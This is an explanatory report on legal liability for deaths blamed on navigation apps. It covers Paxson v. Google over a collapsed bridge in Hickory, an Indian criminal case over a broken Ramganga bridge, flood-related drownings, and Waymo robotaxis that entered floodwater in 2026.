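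Real roads vary too much for that to work. Some open roads carry no reporting phones for years, such as a farm track, the lane to a rarely used cabin, or a drive whose only household uses another app. If 1% of the million roads are like this, the system will flag about 10,000 open roads however long it waits. Only one in a hundred flagged roads would be broken. Closing them all automatically would also cause harm, since the road to an isolated house may be the only way in for an ambulance.

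A sudden drop in traffic is better evidence of a closed road than a lack of traffic alone. Residents presumably used the Snow Creek Bridge until the flood, so a drop to zero in 2013 would have looked different from a lane that was always empty. How clearly the drop showed depends on how many phones in that neighbourhood were sending location data in 2013, and the complaint doesn't give that number.

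The most useful data would have been on whether drivers followed Google's own recommendations. The complaint alleges that Google Maps directed drivers over the bridge every year from 2014. Suppose that 80% of drivers who are told to cross an open bridge do so. The chance that ten in a row would all go another way is then 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The real probability would be higher, because ten refusals by one resident who ignores the app every evening aren't independent. But this test avoids the problem of the empty cabin lane, where nobody refuses the app's directions because it sends nobody there.

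Traffic data also becomes more useful when combined with a user's report. In the example above, a road showing no traffic has about a 1% chance of being broken. If people are a hundred times more likely to report a missing bridge when it is missing than when it is intact, one report raises that chance to about 50%. That would easily justify asking an employee to check an aerial photograph or call the county, though not closing the road automatically.

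The allegation is therefore rather weak if it means that Google should have identified this bridge from the absence of traffic alone, but much stronger if it means that Google should have checked the road's traffic after a resident reported the bridge missing.

### Whether Google owed drivers a duty of care

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. The complaint asserts that map companies have a duty to keep their maps accurate, investigate reports of dangerous errors, and direct customers along safe roads. Few American courts have ruled on whether map companies have such a duty.

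In the closest decided case, a trial judge dismissed the claim against Google. Lauren Rosenberg had followed walking directions from Google Maps to a rural Utah highway with heavy traffic and no sidewalks, where a car hit her, and she sued the driver and Google. *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* (Balasubramani, 2011) explains that the judge relied on ordinary negligence principles and did not rule on Google's argument that the First Amendment protected its directions as speech.

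The judge relied partly on what Rosenberg could see for herself. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Google Maps shows the path to avoiding liability for user injuries* quotes the opinion that Google "was not required to anticipate" that a user would cross without looking for cars. It also notes that Google gave the directions from a remote location.

That reasoning applies less well to Paxson. Highway traffic is an obvious danger to a pedestrian crossing it, but a driver in the rain may not see a hole in an unlit road until it is too late. According to published accounts, Rosenberg's case also did not rest on earlier warnings to Google about that highway. The decision came from a trial judge in Utah, so it does not bind a court in North Carolina.

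The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, gives some support for a duty. It recognises liability for negligently giving false information to someone who reasonably acts on it and suffers physical harm. A route across a missing bridge fits that description fairly well. But courts have been reluctant to apply the principle to publishers with a mass audience, and Google would argue that it is such a publisher.

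If Google did owe a duty, the next question is whether it took reasonable care. Enjuris, a legal information site, notes that Google would not have been negligent if the bridge had fallen on the night of the death, since no map company could be expected to know. The case depends on the two years between the first report and the death.

Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) nevertheless calls the claim against Google a long shot. It argues that Google tries to map the whole world and probably receives an enormous number of edits, some of them malicious, such as those from businesses trying to hurt a competitor. The first report also came during the pandemic, when Google may have had fewer people to check it.

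These are good reasons not to act on every edit immediately, but they are less persuasive as reasons for leaving this one for two years. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested that omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that checking a report costs $10 and that the loss from a death is $10 million. A check is then worth making if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a death. A report of a missing bridge on a road that the app still recommends would almost certainly pass this test, though a correction to a café's opening hours would not. If there are too many reports to check, Google can sort them by danger.

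A North Carolina jury would ask what a reasonable person would have done instead of applying Hand's formula. It would probably also want to know how Google ranked its reports at the time, which only Google's internal records can show.

### Whether a route is a product or information

Different rules govern companies' liability for defective products and for mistaken information. After Paxson's death, the lawyer Wasser (2023) asked in *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?* whether navigation technology counted as a product. American courts came closest to answering this in cases about flight charts and a book on mushrooms.

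Jeppesen, which makes aeronautical charts, lost several cases after plane crashes. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a chart for landing at Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings that appeared to use the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The figures were right, but the court accepted that the misleading presentation made the chart a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld Jeppesen's liability even though the faulty landing procedure on its chart came from the government. By the same reasoning, a map company could be liable for faulty data even if it came from an outside supplier.

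The court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when they picked wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. The judges treated charts differently because charts were technical tools, comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that failed to produce its intended result might count as a product.

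Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) distinguishes the cases by audience. The chart cases involved technical material for a limited group of users. Walking directions are for the general public, so on this view Google Maps resembles the mushroom book.

How people use the information seems to matter more. A reader can compare a mushroom guide with other books before eating anything, while a driver acts on each instruction within seconds and cannot check the data behind it. A spoken direction based on the car's current position is closer to an instrument reading than to a passage in a book. *Winter* also differs from Paxson's case because nobody had told the publisher about the error beforehand.

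The classification matters less in North Carolina than in many other states, because its legislature has ruled out strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) in product cases. Either way, Alicia Paxson would have to show that Google acted unreasonably. Her complaint mentions a defective app only in a list of ways Google was allegedly negligent.

### Section 230 and the Snapchat cases

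Google could also invoke Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A review site, for example, is generally not liable for a customer's false review.

The Section 230 defence would be stronger if the error came from outside map data that Google only displayed. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a website whose software recommended discussion groups and notified users of new posts. Google could argue that its software likewise only arranges other people's data, but Alicia Paxson is suing over a route that Google's own software produced. The residents' reports don't help this defence, since her complaint is that Google ignored them.

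Cases about Snapchat, the messaging app, have made it harder to use Section 230 against claims about an app's design. Snapchat had a "speed filter" that let users add their current speed to photos and videos. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued after a car carrying their sons reached 123 miles an hour and crashed. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim. EFF, a digital rights group that usually defends the law, agreed, because the alleged harm did not come from other users' speech.

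*Maynard v. Snap* took longer and got further in court. In 2015 a 19-year-old driver hit Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia at about 107 miles an hour, leaving him with permanent brain damage. He and his wife alleged that the driver had been trying to reach 100 miles an hour for a Snapchat post. A judge dismissed the claim against the company under Section 230 in January 2017, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Snapchat from Georgia Distracted Driver Crash Claim* (2017) reported. Snapchat's lawyer welcomed the ruling as a precedent for the whole mobile app industry, but it was later overturned.

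*Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (Manins, 2026) describes what followed. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court held that manufacturers must use reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks of harm when designing products, and that the company had to face the Maynards' claims. In August 2026 the trial judge denied the company's request to throw the case out and ruled that a jury should hear it. The parties settled shortly before the trial was due to start on 2 November. The terms are confidential, and nobody admitted liability.

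Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was to blame. The 2022 ruling still stands in Georgia, and Alicia Paxson's lawyers could cite it as persuasive reasoning, though it does not bind North Carolina courts.

Her case is stronger than the Maynards' in one respect, because Paxson was allegedly using Google Maps as Google intended. Snapchat could blame a driver who had chosen to speed, and the company said it warned people against using the app while driving. Her case is weaker in another respect, because Google can argue that Paxson caused his own injuries. Snapchat could not easily argue that about Maynard, who was in the other car.

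California courts have also let claims over app design proceed. According to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024), a judge hearing cases against social media companies dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but allowed the negligence claims. A jury has since found against Instagram and YouTube in a trial over social media addiction, as KPRC reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*.

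### The driver's own fault

Most American states reduce an award in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame. If a jury puts the loss at $1 million and the victim's fault at 10%, the victim receives $900,000. North Carolina keeps the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any negligence by the victim that helped cause the injury normally defeats the claim, so the victim in this example would receive nothing. The rule also applies to wrongful death, so Google could win by persuading a jury that slight carelessness by Paxson contributed to his death.

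Techdirt outlines the argument that Paxson had headlights and that a driver watching the road should notice that part of a bridge is missing. Based on photographs, it also suggests that large weeds or trees were growing across the road and that he may have been driving quite fast. But daylight photographs are poor evidence of what he could see at 11 p.m. in the rain, and the position of a crashed car gives only a rough idea of its speed.

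A driver who takes a second and a half to react needs roughly 180 feet to stop on a wet road at 35 miles an hour, and about 110 feet at 25. Headlights reveal a hole later than they would a fallen tree, because a hole reflects no light. Under North Carolina law, a driver within the speed limit is not automatically negligent for failing to stop within the range of the headlights, but a jury can consider that failure.

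The complaint accuses Google of violating section 99B-4 of the state's statutes, but that section gives manufacturers defences, including one that applies when the user of a product failed to take reasonable care.

Alicia Paxson answers the contributory negligence rule mainly by alleging gross negligence and wilful or wanton conduct. If she proved either, ordinary carelessness by her husband would not defeat the claim. In *Yancey v. Lea* (2001), the North Carolina Supreme Court explained that gross negligence requires conscious or reckless disregard for the safety of others, not just a large amount of ordinary negligence.

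It matters here whether anyone at Google read the resident's reports. The automatic replies prove that Google received them. If the reports sat unread, that looks like ordinary negligence. If an employee read them and left the bridge on the map, or if managers knew that reports of deadly hazards routinely went unread, the case for conscious disregard is much stronger. The continued routing after October 2022 may help show how Google handled such reports, but it cannot have caused a death that had already happened.

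She also seeks punitive damages. To win them for wilful or wanton conduct under North Carolina law, she must show more than gross negligence and prove that an officer, director or manager of the company took part in the conduct or condoned it.

Google may have another defence in its terms of use, where it warns that real conditions may differ from the map and tells people to use their own judgment and accept the risk. North Carolina courts read such clauses narrowly and can refuse to enforce them where public safety is at stake, and the clauses generally do not excuse gross negligence. The warning could still help Google argue that Paxson should have relied on what he could see.

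In *Sushant Gupta v. Google, Inc., et al*, a Santa Clara County Superior Court case, a delivery driver sued for fraud after paying about $204 in tolls despite choosing "No Tolls" in Google Maps. The judge agreed to consider Google's terms but dismissed the case in 2018 for other reasons, including that Gupta had not alleged he was following the toll-free route when he incurred the charges. Alicia Paxson's claim is for negligence, but she too must prove that her husband was following the route Google gave him.

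### Suits over routes into high-crime areas

In October 2023, robbers attacked Jason and Katharine Zoladz as they drove from a Cape Town suburb to the airport using Google Maps. Jason needed three hours of surgery. They sued Google in California, claiming it failed to warn them, according to Top Class Actions' *Lawsuit claims Google Maps route led to violent robbery*. The Star's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports their allegation that South African and American officials had already warned Google about attacks on tourists along the route. Public sources show no ruling in the case.

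The danger was well known locally. DW's *South Africa turns to Google in bid to curb crime* describes two other attacks in or near Nyanga, a township near the airport. Gunmen shot a tourist whose GPS had taken him there by the shortest route, and in August a British surgeon was shot dead while avoiding closed roads. The authorities asked Google to stop offering the route.

As in Hickory, the plaintiffs allege that Google had received warnings. Their case is legally difficult because criminals caused the harm, and American courts are reluctant to make companies protect people from strangers. In 2022 a California appeals court rejected claims against Uber by women who had been abducted by men posing as its drivers. The court held that Uber had no special duty to protect or warn them, and that such crimes, even if foreseeable, were not a necessary part of its app. Google could use the same argument,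 although it chose the route that took the Zoladzes past their attackers, whereas Uber did not put the women into the wrong cars.

Avoiding crime is also harder to build into an app than avoiding a missing bridge. Removing a collapsed bridge from the map takes no usable route away from drivers, but thousands of people live and work in the township of Nyanga and need directions there. In November 2023, Google's South African director said that the app would start guiding users around Nyanga and might also avoid others among some 58 areas that the authorities considered crime hotspots. TopAuto's *Google Maps changes tune on plan to avoid dangerous areas* reports that the company later changed course.

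Property owners can also be sued over traffic that an app sends them. *Colorado homeowner sued after he says 'major navigation app' directed a driver* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a lawsuit against a man who blames an app for sending a driver into a wall outside his home. The suit reportedly claims that his private drive has become a public thoroughfare. If courts accepted that argument, an app's mistakes could increase the legal duties of private road owners.

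### The status of Paxson v. Google

The outcome of the Hickory case is unknown. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023), published by the plaintiff's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, gives the case number as 23CV026335-910. Searches up to December 2026 found no court record of a ruling, settlement or trial date, so the case may still be pending. The parties may also have settled privately, as Snapchat and the Maynards did after ten years, in which case a court might never decide whether Google owed Philip Paxson a duty of care.

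## The unfinished bridge in Uttar Pradesh and the criminal case

Three men on their way to a wedding died early on 24 November 2024 when their car went off the end of a broken bridge over the Ramganga river in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Their families said they had been following Google Maps. The police opened a homicide case against four government engineers and also investigated an official of Google Maps, whereas the Hickory case was a suit for compensation by Philip Paxson's widow. A homicide case like this one depends on what particular people knew, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

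### A road that had once been open

Most reports called the bridge unfinished or under construction. Jagran's *3 मौतों के बाद भी 5 बार अटकी फाइल!*, a Hindi newspaper report from October 2026, gives a different history. Construction began in 2021, and the bridge opened in April 2023 at a cost of 420 million rupees. Later that year a flood washed away the approach road connecting it to the bank.

A police officer quoted in AFP's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024) also dated the flood to 2023, but another officer, Ashutosh Shivam, placed it in 2024, according to PTI's *PWD Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case*. The earlier date seems more likely because Jagran's full chronology matches it. If so, the engineers had at least ten months to block the road, and Google's map was probably correct when it first showed the bridge.

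Shivam said the approach had no safety barriers or warning signs. According to the BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*, people who lived nearby knew about the damage and avoided the bridge, but the three men came from outside the area.

PTI names them as Nitin and Ajit, brothers aged 30 from Farrukhabad district, and Amit, 40, from Mainpuri district. It says they were driving from Noida, near Delhi, to Faridpur in Bareilly district. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) reports that they started from Gurugram, on the other side of Delhi, and that Ajit also went by Vivek.

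The reports disagree on the time of the crash, which matters more because a driver can see a gap much sooner in daylight. PTI says early Sunday, while Heise's *India* says Saturday evening, in poor visibility. The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead* says about 10 a.m., which could be when somebody found the car.

### The evidence that the driver was following the app

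On the first day, police told reporters they suspected the navigation system had misled the driver, and by Monday they were stating it as fact. Kerala Kaumudi's *Probe against Google Maps after car falls into river* (2024) says the investigation of Google was based on what the families had told police. ETV Bharat published images of the route Google Maps had shown and the one that replaced it, which supports the claim that the app treated the bridge as open but doesn't show that the driver was using it that night. The men's phones or Google's records might show whether he was, but none of these reports says that police examined them.

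The families' account is still plausible. Google Maps is the most popular navigation app in India, and three people who didn't know the area had little other reason to choose a road that local people avoided.

A competing app might not have saved them. Raj Bhagat Palanichamy, a remote-sensing expert, posted that Mappls, an app owned by the Indian company MapmyIndia, also showed the route over the bridge, according to the news site Rest of World. In February 2025 a member of India's Parliament cited the deaths as a reason to support Indian alternatives to Google Maps. If Palanichamy was right, the deaths were a poor example for that argument, because both companies had missed the gap, which suggests that information about the closure was hard to get. In Hickory, by contrast, at least one competitor's map eventually showed the break in the road.

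### What the police case says

Indian police open an investigation into a serious offence by registering a first information report, or FIR. When Indian newspapers say that police have "booked" someone, they mean that police have named that person as an accused in an FIR, which isn't a formal charge. If the police think they have enough evidence, they later file a charge sheet, and a court decides whether to put the accused on trial.

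The district magistrate, Nidhi Srivastava, told PTI that the FIR was against two assistant engineers and two junior engineers of the state's Public Works Department, and "unknown persons". A regional officer of Google Maps was under investigation, but the FIR did not yet name him. ETV Bharat lists Google's regional manager among the accused. The magistrate's description is more specific and does not rule out police adding him later.

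Heise, citing The Hindu, reported that several local government employees had been arrested. PTI, BBC and ETV Bharat describe only a police case, so "arrested" is probably a mistranslation of "booked".

The FIR cites section 105 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which punishes culpable homicide not amounting to murder. This penal code replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024 and applies here because the men died after it took effect. India TV (2024) instead cited section 304 of the old code, which is the equivalent provision according to a comparison table from the Allahabad High Court.

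### What the accused must have known

Under the definition in devgan.in's *BNS Section 100*, culpable homicide requires that the accused intended to cause death, intended to cause an injury likely to cause death, or knew that the act was likely to cause death. Nobody has suggested that the engineers wanted to hurt anyone, so the case against them depends on whether they knew that death was likely. The maximum sentence for culpable homicide with that knowledge but no intent is ten years in prison and a fine, according to lawx.in's *Section 105 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*. Causing death by negligence is a separate offence that does not require this knowledge and generally carries up to five years.

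The code illustrates culpable homicide with a person who lays sticks and turf over a pit, knowing that this is likely to kill somebody. Another person thinks the ground is firm, steps on it and dies. The bridge was a similar trap for a driver who didn't know about the gap, but the river had made the gap and the engineers had failed to block it.

Indian criminal law treats an illegal omission as an act, so prosecutors would need to show that the engineers had a legal duty to close the road. The Motor Vehicles Act offers some support, since it has required the authorities and contractors responsible for a road to follow the central government's safety standards from 2019 onward. If a breach leads to a death, the penalty is a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, or about $1,200 in 2024. For a prison sentence of up to ten years, prosecutors must prove much more than a breach.

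India's Supreme Court set a demanding test for culpable homicide in *Keshub Mahindra v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1996), a case about the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal. The court reduced the charges against managers of the chemical plant from culpable homicide to causing death by negligence. It said that even if the plant was defective, the evidence did not show the managers knew that operating it on the night of the leak was likely to kill people.

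The engineers could similarly argue that they knew the bridge was broken but did not expect a stranger to drive onto it at night. This argument would be less convincing for a road than for a chemical plant, because a public road that ends in mid-air is an obvious danger to drivers. The engineers would have a better defence if they had put up barriers that somebody else removed without their knowledge.

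Earlier accidents would be the best evidence against the engineers. Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed* reports that, according to local people, the lack of safety measures had already caused several accidents there. If the engineers had heard about them, they could hardly claim that another was unexpected. But the newspaper gives no dates or details for the earlier accidents, and it says the men were going to a temple, which conflicts with the other accounts.

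The case against Google's official is much weaker. In *Sunil Bharti Mittal v. CBI* (2015), the Supreme Court held that executives are not criminally responsible for a company's offence just because of their position. Unless a statute says otherwise, prosecutors need evidence that the executive took an active part in the offence with criminal intent. A regional manager who had never heard of this bridge could not have known that showing it as a road was likely to kill anyone.

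### Whether anyone had told Google

No published account mentions anyone reporting the gap to Google before the crash. Shivam said only that the change "had not been updated in the system". In Hickory, by contrast, Google acknowledged a resident's report by email.

Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who founded a mapping company, told the BBC that Google receives millions of complaints a day and gives priority to those that concern heavy traffic or come from the authorities. Before a correction reaches the map, he said, a map operator normally checks it against satellite images, government notices and Street View, Google's street-level photographs.

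A damaged rural bridge is likely to get little attention under this system. Once local people stop using it, few drivers are left to report the damage. Street View may not help either, because the Indian government did not allow it until 2022. By the end of 2023 it covered about 3,000 cities, but India has nearly 650,000 villages.

Ranking complaints by traffic makes sense for jams but not for missing bridges. A jam that delays 5,000 drivers by five minutes each wastes about 417 hours in total. A missing bridge with a 1% chance of killing one person with 40 years left to live means an expected loss of about 3,500 hours of life. In this case, the bridge should come first, even if only a few cars a month go near it.

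Reports from the public don't always lead to corrections. A senior manager at Navi Mumbai International Airport told Rest of World that he had submitted more than half a dozen forms over three years to correct the route to the airport, without success. Muskan Thareja, a mapping specialist, said that many users lack the digital skills to report problems.

Google might also have noticed a sudden drop in traffic. The drop could have been clearer here than in Hickory because more drivers in 2023 than in 2013 carried phones that reported their location. If ten of these phones a day had crossed the bridge at random times, a day with none would occur by chance about once in 60 years. Two such days in a row would almost certainly mean that something had stopped the traffic.

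A drop in the number of phones crossing the bridge would justify checking a satellite image once the water had gone down. It would not prove the bridge was broken, since a flood also keeps people at home. But no published data show how many phones crossed the bridge while it was open.

Indian lawyers disagree about whether a navigation company can be liable for such accidents. Saima Khan, an advocate, told the BBC that India's Information Technology Act protects Google as an intermediary, a platform that passes on other people's information. She added that Google might still be liable for negligence if it had received correct information in time and failed to fix the map. Nair thinks the terms of service protect the company.

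The families might also try consumer law. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* describes a dispute over whether Google Maps counts as a service under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, which excludes services provided free of charge. Drivers pay nothing to use the app, but Google earns money from advertising in it.

### The wall that went up afterwards

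By 27 November, three days after the crash, the Public Works Department had built a wall and barricades at the entrance to the bridge and put up road-closure signs. Google had removed the route from its map. Both could evidently have acted earlier with little effort or expense.

The department had the greater responsibility. It knew, or should have known, about the damage to its own bridge, while Google had to learn of it from somebody else or infer it from traffic. A wall also stops drivers who use another app, have no phone signal or use no app, whereas deleting the road from Google Maps protects only people who use that map.

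Arnav Gupta, a product engineer who has worked at Meta, told Rest of World that Google should not be liable because it is "not a public utility". He said local agencies should keep companies and citizens informed. He is right about the agencies, but private companies can also owe people reasonable care. Google's share of the blame depends mainly on whether it had received a warning or had traffic data that should have prompted a check.

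A duty to barricade a road does not necessarily include a duty to tell map companies that it is closed. According to Nair, India, unlike Singapore, has no system in which authorities record road changes for navigation apps to use. Even if an engineer had put up a sign at the Ramganga bridge, every map could therefore have stayed the same. After the deaths, the magistrate said officials had instructed the department and the state bridge corporation to inspect all roads, bridges, flyovers and underpasses. She did not mention reporting closures to the apps.

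### What has changed since 2024

A year later, *Google Maps in India* (Ramani, 2025) announced that the National Highways Authority of India would begin sharing information on closures and repairs in near real time. Google was also receiving closure information from traffic police in 18 cities, compared with eight in an earlier Google announcement.

These arrangements would probably not have covered the Ramganga bridge, which was outside any city and belonged to a state department, not the national highways authority. Google still relies largely on its users for information about such roads, and they report about 150,000 disruptions a day across India. Ramani, who manages Google Maps in India, also advised drivers to stay alert because conditions can change quickly.

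Little has been published about the criminal case. By 27 November 2024, officials had sent the state government an investigation report and a letter requesting action against the four engineers. Jagran later wrote that the authorities had taken action against engineers, but did not say what action. Searches up to December 2026 turned up no published findings and no report of a charge sheet, trial or conviction involving the engineers or anyone at Google.

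The Ramganga case may still be open, even though no charge is known after two years. Indian law sets no time limit for prosecuting an offence this serious, and some investigations take much longer. LiveLaw's *Bridge Collapse Cases Pending Since 2009* (2026) reports that the high court of Jharkhand, another Indian state, gave police three months to finish investigating bridge collapses in cases that had been pending since 2009. Police can also act faster. Webindia123's *Satya Niketan building collapse* (2026) reports that they filed a charge sheet against six people, including for culpable homicide, within about two months of a building collapse in Delhi on 6 September 2026.

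Police still open cases against road officials before identifying who was responsible. In November 2026 they booked unnamed officials of the highways authority and a public works department after four people died in Dehradun, according to Hindustan Times' *NHAI, PWD officials, truck driver booked in separate FIRs after four killed* (2026).

The bridge had still not been repaired in October 2026. After engineers from IIT Roorkee, a technical university, surveyed it, officials estimated that repairs would cost 1.4 billion rupees, more than three times the bridge's original price. The state's finance committee had repeatedly objected, and the region's commissioner had written to the government asking it to release the money.

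## Flooded roads and desert detours

The bridges in Hickory and Uttar Pradesh stayed broken for months or years, so one correction to the map would have been enough. But floodwater can close a road and drain away within a day. Desert tracks do exist where the map shows them, but an ordinary car may not be able to drive along them. In both situations drivers can usually stay safe by accepting a delay, but an app that minimises travel time is built to avoid delays.

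### The van in the Banas river

On the night of 26 August 2025, the Banas river in Rajasthan, India, swept away a van carrying nine members of one family home from a temple. According to NDTV's *3 Killed As Family Van Swept Away In River*, police said the driver was relying on Google Maps. The van got stuck on the Somi-Upreda bridge, a low crossing that had been closed for several months. The passengers broke a window and climbed onto the roof, and one phoned a relative, who called the police. Rescuers reached five of them, but the current had already carried away two women and their daughters, aged six and four.

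Reports differ on how much the app contributed to the accident. *Rajasthan Tragedy* (Godha, 2025) says the crossing had been closed for three years, not months, and Lokmat Times' *Rajasthan* (2025) calls the bridge dilapidated. Whether the closure had lasted months or years, Google had time to correct the map, as it had in Hickory. But Mathrubhumi reports that policemen stationed nearby had repeatedly warned against crossing. If so, the driver followed the app despite warnings from people who could see the river.

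The district police chief, Manish Tripathi, said that all routes across the river were closed because of the surge, and that the driver had crossed one closed bridge before reaching this one. A routing system with data on only some closures will offer whichever crossing still looks open. If Google had received the closures for the better bridges but not for this one, it would have been more likely to route drivers over the worst crossing. The reports do not establish whether this happened. The safe choice that night was to stay on the near bank, but a search for the quickest route will not suggest that while any crossing appears usable.

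### Two doctors in Kerala

The evidence against the app is weaker in an October 2023 case that many people on social media blamed on Google Maps. Two young doctors, Advaith and Ajmal, drowned in the southern state of Kerala when their car went into the Periyar river in heavy rain shortly after midnight. Three other people in the car survived.

Police told NDTV that the group was following Google Maps but went straight where the app suggested a left turn. According to South First's *Death of two Kerala doctors sparks a debate* (2023), the survivors said the driver had mistaken the river for a waterlogged road and that the app was not to blame. Kerala Kaumudi (2023) reported instead that the map pointed left at a junction half a kilometre before the river, where the way home was to the right. In both accounts the app indicated a left turn, but they differ on whether left was correct and whether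 the driver took it.

The road ended at the river with warning boards but no barricades, according to News On AIR's *2 drown as car falls into Periyar river in Kerala*. Someone who has been driving through standing water in the dark could easily mistake a river for another flooded stretch of road. A barrier might protect a driver who is correctly told to turn left but misses the turn.

### Why water is hard for an app

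Water on a flooded road can rise in the time a driver takes to reach it. In June 2021 Nina Barake, a 20-year-old farmhand in Victoria, Australia, drowned on her usual route to work at a floodway, a low crossing that floods when the river is high. No app was involved. In *Finding into Death without Inquest*, the coroner, David Ryan, collected witnesses' readings from roadside depth markers. The water was 1.5 to 1.6 metres deep at about 9:45 a.m. and 2.2 metres deep between 10:00 and 10:30. It therefore rose 15 centimetres every three to eleven minutes.

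Ryan cites research that 15 centimetres of slow-flowing water can move a small car. If water rises quickly enough, a dry road could become dangerous while a driver following directions is still ten minutes away. Another route to Barake's workplace would have taken about ten minutes longer.

Apps also lack measurements of water depth. In December 2023 Barry Howard, 75, drowned at a ford in Norfolk, England, on his way home from a football match. According to BBC News' *Man died in river after road closure sign removed*, he had told a friend he was taking another route to avoid the match traffic. Nothing in the inquest's findings suggests he was using an app. In *Barry Howard*, the coroner, Samantha Goward (2024), found that the road-closed signs were lying face down and that the flood began about 40 metres before the sign for the ford. He could not have read the depth gauge until he was some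 way into the water.

An app that relies only on the speeds of passing phones has even less information about a flood than a driver at the water's edge. But the council had closed the road seven weeks earlier, so the app could have shown the closure, even if the roadside sign had fallen over.

Traffic speeds are a poor measure of water depth, since cars slow down in much the same way for heavy rain, a crash or a flooded dip. Suppose a mile of road with a dip normally takes 2 minutes and the detour takes 5. As water fills the dip, cars slow to 10 miles an hour, the mile takes 6 minutes, and the app sends drivers on the detour. When the water gets too deep to cross, drivers turn back, and after a while no phone reports a crossing. If the app replaces missing live speeds with past ones, its estimate returns to 2 minutes and it recommends the flooded road again.

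Waze could automatically mark a busy road as closed when it floods, but probably not a country lane at night. The app would then treat the flooded lane as a fast route, as it may have treated the evacuated streets of Bel-Air.

### Warnings that leave the route unchanged

The day after the doctors died, Kerala's police advised drivers to avoid unfamiliar routes in the monsoon. According to South First, the police warned that a route with less traffic may not be safer and that monsoon diversions may be missing from the map. They also asked drivers to report blocked roads through the app.

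In autumn 2024 Google added flooded roads to the hazards that drivers can report and see in Google Maps, along with poor visibility and unploughed snow. Drivers can also report floods in Waze. Such a report puts a warning on the map but doesn't mark the road as closed. If flood reports work like Waze's jam reports, which only inform other drivers, the recommended route can still run through the water until someone marks a closure or slow traffic makes another road quicker.

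Google also forecasts river floods up to a week ahead and shows warnings in Search and Maps. The warnings help people decide whether to travel, but a forecast for a stretch of river doesn't give the depth of water in a particular underpass.

An app could avoid reported floods by default and let drivers override it, as Waze already does with evacuation zones it has received in advance. If the app only adds a warning, the driver sees an icon advising against the road while hearing a spoken direction to take it. Closing a road after every report would be excessive, because the water may be a harmless puddle or may have drained by the time the next car arrives.

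That default would be worthwhile even with little evidence of danger. For a driver with 40 years left to live, ten minutes is about one two-millionth of the remaining time. If a crossing saves ten minutes but has even a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, it therefore loses more time on average than it saves.

### Driverless cars in floodwater

If a navigation app directs a driver to a flooded road, the driver can stop at the water's edge and lose only time. In a driverless taxi, software must both choose the road and decide whether to enter the water. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities, and its cars had problems in floods at least three times in 2026.

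The first known case was in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The water swept it into a creek. The Next Web attributes the accident to the software having no rule that made the car stop for water in its path.

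Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles by changing how they operated, without bringing them into a garage. On the day of the accident, it had already used weather limits and map changes to restrict the cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy and requires an amended report once there is a final remedy. Searches up to December 2026 found no such report.

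The interim remedy restricted where and when the cars could drive, although the problem in San Antonio was how the car reacted to water. Such restrictions work only if somebody can predict the flood. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour. A Waymo reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flood alerts the company monitors, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

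Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in a Waymo that day. AJC (2026) reports that her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours and that the car got stuck three times. First it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a remote employee had to reverse it out. Then it entered a flooded road at normal speed and stopped in the water for five to ten minutes. The third time, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane although cars were getting through in the shallower left-hand lane, and an employee had to reverse it out again. Waymo suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

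A better route might have avoided the bridge, but it would not have corrected the choice of lane. Entering a flooded road at normal speed suggests that the car either did not detect the water or estimated that it was shallow. The San Antonio car detected the danger but kept driving. Better closure data would not fix either fault if the car met unreported water.

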